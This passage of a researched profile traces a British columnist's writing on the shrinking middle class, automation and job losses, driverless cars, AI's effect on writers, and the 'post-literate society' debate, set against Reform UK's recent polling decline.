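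Reform has since slipped. Jeffery (2026), in *Reform is losing its grip on the Right*, reported in October that the Conservatives had overtaken Reform in The Economist's polling tracker for the first time since January 2025. Among people who did not vote in 2024, Reform's support had fallen from a peak of 63 per cent to 26 per cent. YouGov's November poll had the two parties level on 22 per cent. Their combined 44 per cent is about what Johnson's Conservatives won alone in 2019, so right-wing voters have split between two parties rather than dwindled as England's Catholics did.

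The split has changed the Conservative Party, which West counted among the institutions that liberals run. Its leader, Kemi Badenoch, now requires candidates to support leaving the European Convention on Human Rights and abandoning the Net Zero commitments. But many of the party's right-wing members have gone to Reform (Jeffery, 2026, *Reform UK has hollowed out the Tory Right*), and it has reportedly paused its candidate selections because local associations were choosing too many centrists.

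## West's writing on jobs, smartphones and AI

In 2013, West described the middle class as dying out, as he later did conservatives. Most of his writing on technology and work dates from 2013 and 2014, when he worried about what computers were doing to the kind of jobs his readers had. More recently he has written about smartphones, AI and what has happened to reading.

### The missing middle class

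In July 2013, West wrote a post headlined "Internet news is driving us apart, not bringing us together". In it he congratulated the Duke and Duchess of Cambridge and noted that their baby already had a long Wikipedia entry but no name.

On 24 August 2013, The Spectator published *The missing middle*, a much more ambitious article that West wrote with Fraser Nelson, the magazine's editor. They argued that the British middle class was "actually shrinking and sinking". Half a century earlier, the average earner could expect a reasonably sized house, dependable healthcare, a decent education and a reliable pension, but West and Nelson thought only the rich would soon have all of these. The average earner's real pay had fallen by about 10 per cent since the financial crash, while the best-paid 1 per cent took a record 14 per cent of all salaries.

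West and Nelson gave several causes and ranked technology and foreign competition as the most significant. Their argument about technology relied on *Who Owns the Future?* by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality. Lanier argues that digital networks let a handful of employees do what once took thousands, and that most of the money goes to whoever owns the biggest computers. One of his examples is photography. Kodak employed more than 140,000 people at its height, whereas Instagram, whose users supply the photographs for nothing, had 13 when Facebook bought it in 2012. West and Nelson took from Lanier the claim that technology and the free flow of information remove secure middle-class jobs and concentrate wealth at the very top. They left out his remedy, that companies should pay people for their data.

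In this process, called hollowing out, mid-paid, mid-skilled jobs disappear while jobs at the top and bottom remain, so the economy comes to look like an hourglass. West and Nelson associated that shape with countries such as Brazil and Turkey, and feared that Britain was developing it just as those countries were growing a middle class.

West and Nelson's evidence fits Lanier's theory less well than they supposed. They wrote about research chemists, paralegals and clerks whose work was going abroad, and about Microsoft, Pfizer and Philips doing more of their research in China. In those cases workers abroad had taken the jobs, and computers had only made it easier to send the work there. Only one of their experts, Stephen Overell of the Work Foundation, spoke of software replacing managers and administrators. Much of the rest of the article concerns house prices, school fees and savings rates.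 West and Nelson blamed much of this on the Bank of England, which was deliberately pushing up the value of assets owned mostly by the rich.

They also hardly mention immigration, except in a complaint that the country was too obsessed with it to notice how many skilled people were leaving. Four months earlier, in *The Diversity Illusion*, West had written that immigrants lowered the wages of trade union members. Immigration, software and Chinese laboratories could all have held down British pay at once, but they call for different policies, and West never tried to work out how much each mattered.

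In *For the middle classes, things can only get worse*, a post accompanying the article, West answered the objection that the financial crash was to blame by pointing out that median income had been flat or falling since 2004 and that real wages had not risen since 2005. This is a fair answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's quotation from Michael Boehm, an academic at the London School of Economics, who said that average American income had not increased since the 1980s and that "Britain is similar". If British wages stalled only in the mid-2000s, they had presumably been rising while personal computers spread through offices.

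The post is also more generous to capitalism than the article. Online competition had put West's local bookshop out of business, and outside the empty premises he saw a poster suggesting that Marxism deserved another look. He remarked drily that it had been "such a success the first time". West wrote that on a global scale capitalism had "never been better for humanity", and he linked the decline of the British middle class to the escape of millions from poverty in India, China and elsewhere.

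In The Spectator's *Letters* (2013), a former comprehensive pupil who worked for an aerospace company gave a different account, reporting being able to rent a flat, go on holiday and save a little on not much more than a graduate's starting salary. One employee's experience is weak evidence, and the letter writer was renting, whereas West and Nelson were complaining partly about house prices. Lansley (2013), in *Broke*, a review of a book by David Boyle that West cites, called the evidence of middle-class decline "clear-cut" in the United States, and West and Nelson wrote as though it were equally clear in Britain.

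That August, Sebastian Payne announced West as a guest on The Spectator's podcast, to discuss whether the government was to blame for the middle-class squeeze and whether anything could reverse it. By the autumn West was calling it his "sujet du bore" at north London dinner parties.

### Drivers and columnists

On 18 June 2014 The Spectator held a public debate titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Put My Job At Risk?* West was not on the panel, but he advertised the event that day in a post, *Debate*, in which he asked whether Karl Marx had been right about capitalism and reprinted the passage on Lanier and outsourcing from the year before. Microsoft, named in that passage as a company shifting research to China, was the magazine's partner for the event.

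The rest of the post was new. West predicted that automated driving would be "the next big thing" and would put taxi drivers, lorry drivers and railway workers out of work. He was sympathetic to drivers here, even though he is a cyclist and had opened a post the previous autumn with the words "I hate drivers".

He then asked what would become of people who lacked the skills for the jobs that remained or, "a point rarely made", the cognitive ability. The question matters because politicians usually promise to retrain people whose jobs disappear, which is little help to someone who could not do the new job however good the course. It is also typical of West, who in 2013 mocked left-wing journalists for their horror at the idea that intelligence is partly inherited. He offered no answer, and did not say whether the state should support such people, pay employers to keep them on or slow automation.

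West admitted that he might be biased, because much of journalism had already gone. He thought a computer program might one day replace columnists by turning any event into the subject it had been "programmed to be obsessed with".

The panel was divided, according to Watson's *Spectator Event report*. Andrew Blake of Microsoft foresaw a new industrial revolution and described the robot receptionist at the company's headquarters. The journalist Bryan Appleyard said artificial intelligence was "a marketing slogan" that did not exist and would not exist for the foreseeable future. He still thought more powerful computers threatened jobs, and at one point he proposed unplugging them. Nicola Smith of the Trades Union Congress held the view closest to West's. She said technology could raise employment without the rewards being shared fairly, and she wanted the government to protect workers.

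Watson quotes only one speaker, Jamie Bartlett of Demos, on a danger beyond work, "a risk that computers will take over". Bartlett expected the dangerous extremists of the future to be enemies of technology. But he also said real machine intelligence always seemed to be 20 years away, and the panel laughed off Eugene Goostman, a program that had just persuaded some judges it was a 13-year-old boy. Appleyard's forecast has proved the least accurate. West's joke about columnists has come true, in that anyone can now ask a chatbot for an article on any subject from any fixed point of view.

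### What happened to the jobs

Driverless cars have taken longer than West implied. In October 2026, O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, reported that Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were testing robotaxis in London. Wayve had begun to carry passengers the month before, and on the same day the GMB union called for a slower introduction so that the country could plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, wrote that a couple of dozen were being tested, each still with a safety driver. He had overtaken one that was stuck in the middle of a one-way road, unable to determine whether a car that was parking was in its way.

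Twelve years after West's post, job losses among London's drivers were still only a forecast. The transport minister, Heidi Alexander, claimed that driverless cars would create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar doubted this because he was sure thousands of drivers would lose their jobs, and he complained that she had not explained where the new ones would come from. The public seems to share West's fear. According to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, British people are the most uncomfortable in the world about riding in a driverless car, and job losses are what they fear most.

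AI affected some writers sooner. In December 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a copywriter who had gone from running a career with "all the hope in the world" to editing AI drafts at a steep discount. Willison hoped that an economy full of AI would place more value on clear writing, but the people interviewed had not found that it did. These are personal accounts from people with reason to be unhappy, so they show that the damage happens but not how common it is. They suggest that West had the order wrong, because he worried most about people without the ability for mental work, and machines were soon doing mental work.

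The copywriters' stories can't show whether Lanier was right about wealth, and neither could a fall in the number of office jobs. White-collar workers include well-paid lawyers and modestly paid clerks, so a fall in the total could mean that only middle-income jobs are disappearing or that high-paying ones are too. To tell which, one would need to know what the lost jobs had paid and who gained from the money employers saved.

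### A post-literate society

In September 2025 West published "Lies, damned lies, and crime statistics" in the newsletter, with the subtitle "News diets in a post-literate society". A post-literate society is one whose members can read but take in most of their information from video, sound and short messages. West discussed the idea on 8 December with the philosopher Kathleen Stock and James Marriott, a columnist for The Times, at UnHerd's *The slop-ification of literature* (2025), a public event at the magazine's London club. The title refers to AI slop, which is writing and pictures that people make cheaply and in bulk with AI, with little care for quality.

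The theory comes from Marriott, whose *The dawn of the post-literate society* describes how eighteenth-century readers stopped rereading the same two or three books all their lives and began to read everything they could find, from newspapers to theology. He thinks that new ideas about God, politics and the purpose of life spread through Europe as a result. If so, a society that gives up reading may lose some of what reading made possible. An UnHerd article on his argument explained that people need writing to build long chains of thought that others can check, and that nobody could dictate Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* from memory. Marriott's essay became a book, which Penguin Random House (2026) published in the United States that October and advertised as an instant Sunday Times bestseller.

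People read less than they used to. The Reading Agency, a British charity, reported in 2024 that half of UK adults regularly read for pleasure, down from 58 per cent in 2015. In the United States, Jessica Bone and colleagues (2025) found that 28 per cent of people read for pleasure on an average day in 2004 and 16 per cent in 2023. Nearly all of that fall came before chatbots were in general use, so AI can't have caused much of it. Smartphones are a more likely cause, though the decline began before them. *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, a response to Marriott, lists ten inventions that had made authors matter less since Dickens's day, beginning with radio and ending with AI. West had seen something similar at *Nuts* in 2004, three years before the first iPhone, when the marketing expert wanted 150-word articles.

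*The Slop-ification of Literature* (2025), a blog post by an audience member, reports that West and the two other speakers made essentially the same argument, that AI and smartphones had brought on a new dark age of endless scrolling and that people should read more and scroll less. The discussion also covered taking smartphones out of classrooms and keeping children under 16 off social media. The post does not specify who said what, so no particular phrase or proposal can safely be attributed to West.

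The blogger partly agreed with the speakers but thought they had treated people as passive victims of the technology companies. In his view, people love their phones and give in to them willingly, and what the speakers called brain rot is "what most people experience as happiness". He recommended less Jane Austen and more of the German philosopher Heidegger, who thought the danger of technology lay in how it makes us see the world, not in the machines themselves.

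Marriott's side can accept that people choose the screen. UnHerd says outright that people can read and most choose not to. The two sides disagree about whether that choice settles the matter. People also choose to smoke, and a person who would like to read more may still pick up the phone every evening. The blogger's argument is weakest on children, whom adults routinely protect from their own choices.

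West's case here is weakened by his own inconsistency about whether people's behaviour shows what makes them happy. In a March 2014 article defending old-fashioned gallantry towards women, he argued that sexual freedom and a money-obsessed culture often make people miserable, even though people plainly want both. That argument would help him against the blogger. But in the same passage, which the blogger quoted approvingly five years later, West wrote, "Ethnic diversity we know makes people unhappy because they vote with their feet." If moving house proves that people dislike diversity, then spending several hours a day on TikTok ought to prove that they like TikTok.

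### How much he writes about AI

Very little of West's work is about AI. In November 2026, the first page of his Spectator archive listed 20 articles and podcasts going back to spring 2025, none with a headline about AI. Of eight posts on the newsletter's front page in September 2025, only the one on news diets was even loosely related to AI, and none of the four newest posts in Reletter's mid-2026 listing were.

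No post devoted to AI has turned up in the newsletter's issues from 2023 to 2026, whether on writers' livelihoods, schools, unemployment or superintelligence. West also appears not to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause human extinction, how to make its goals match what people intend, or how governments should regulate it. Much of the newsletter is for paying subscribers, so he may have mentioned any of these topics there in passing. Readers can't infer his views on them from his general gloom about social change.
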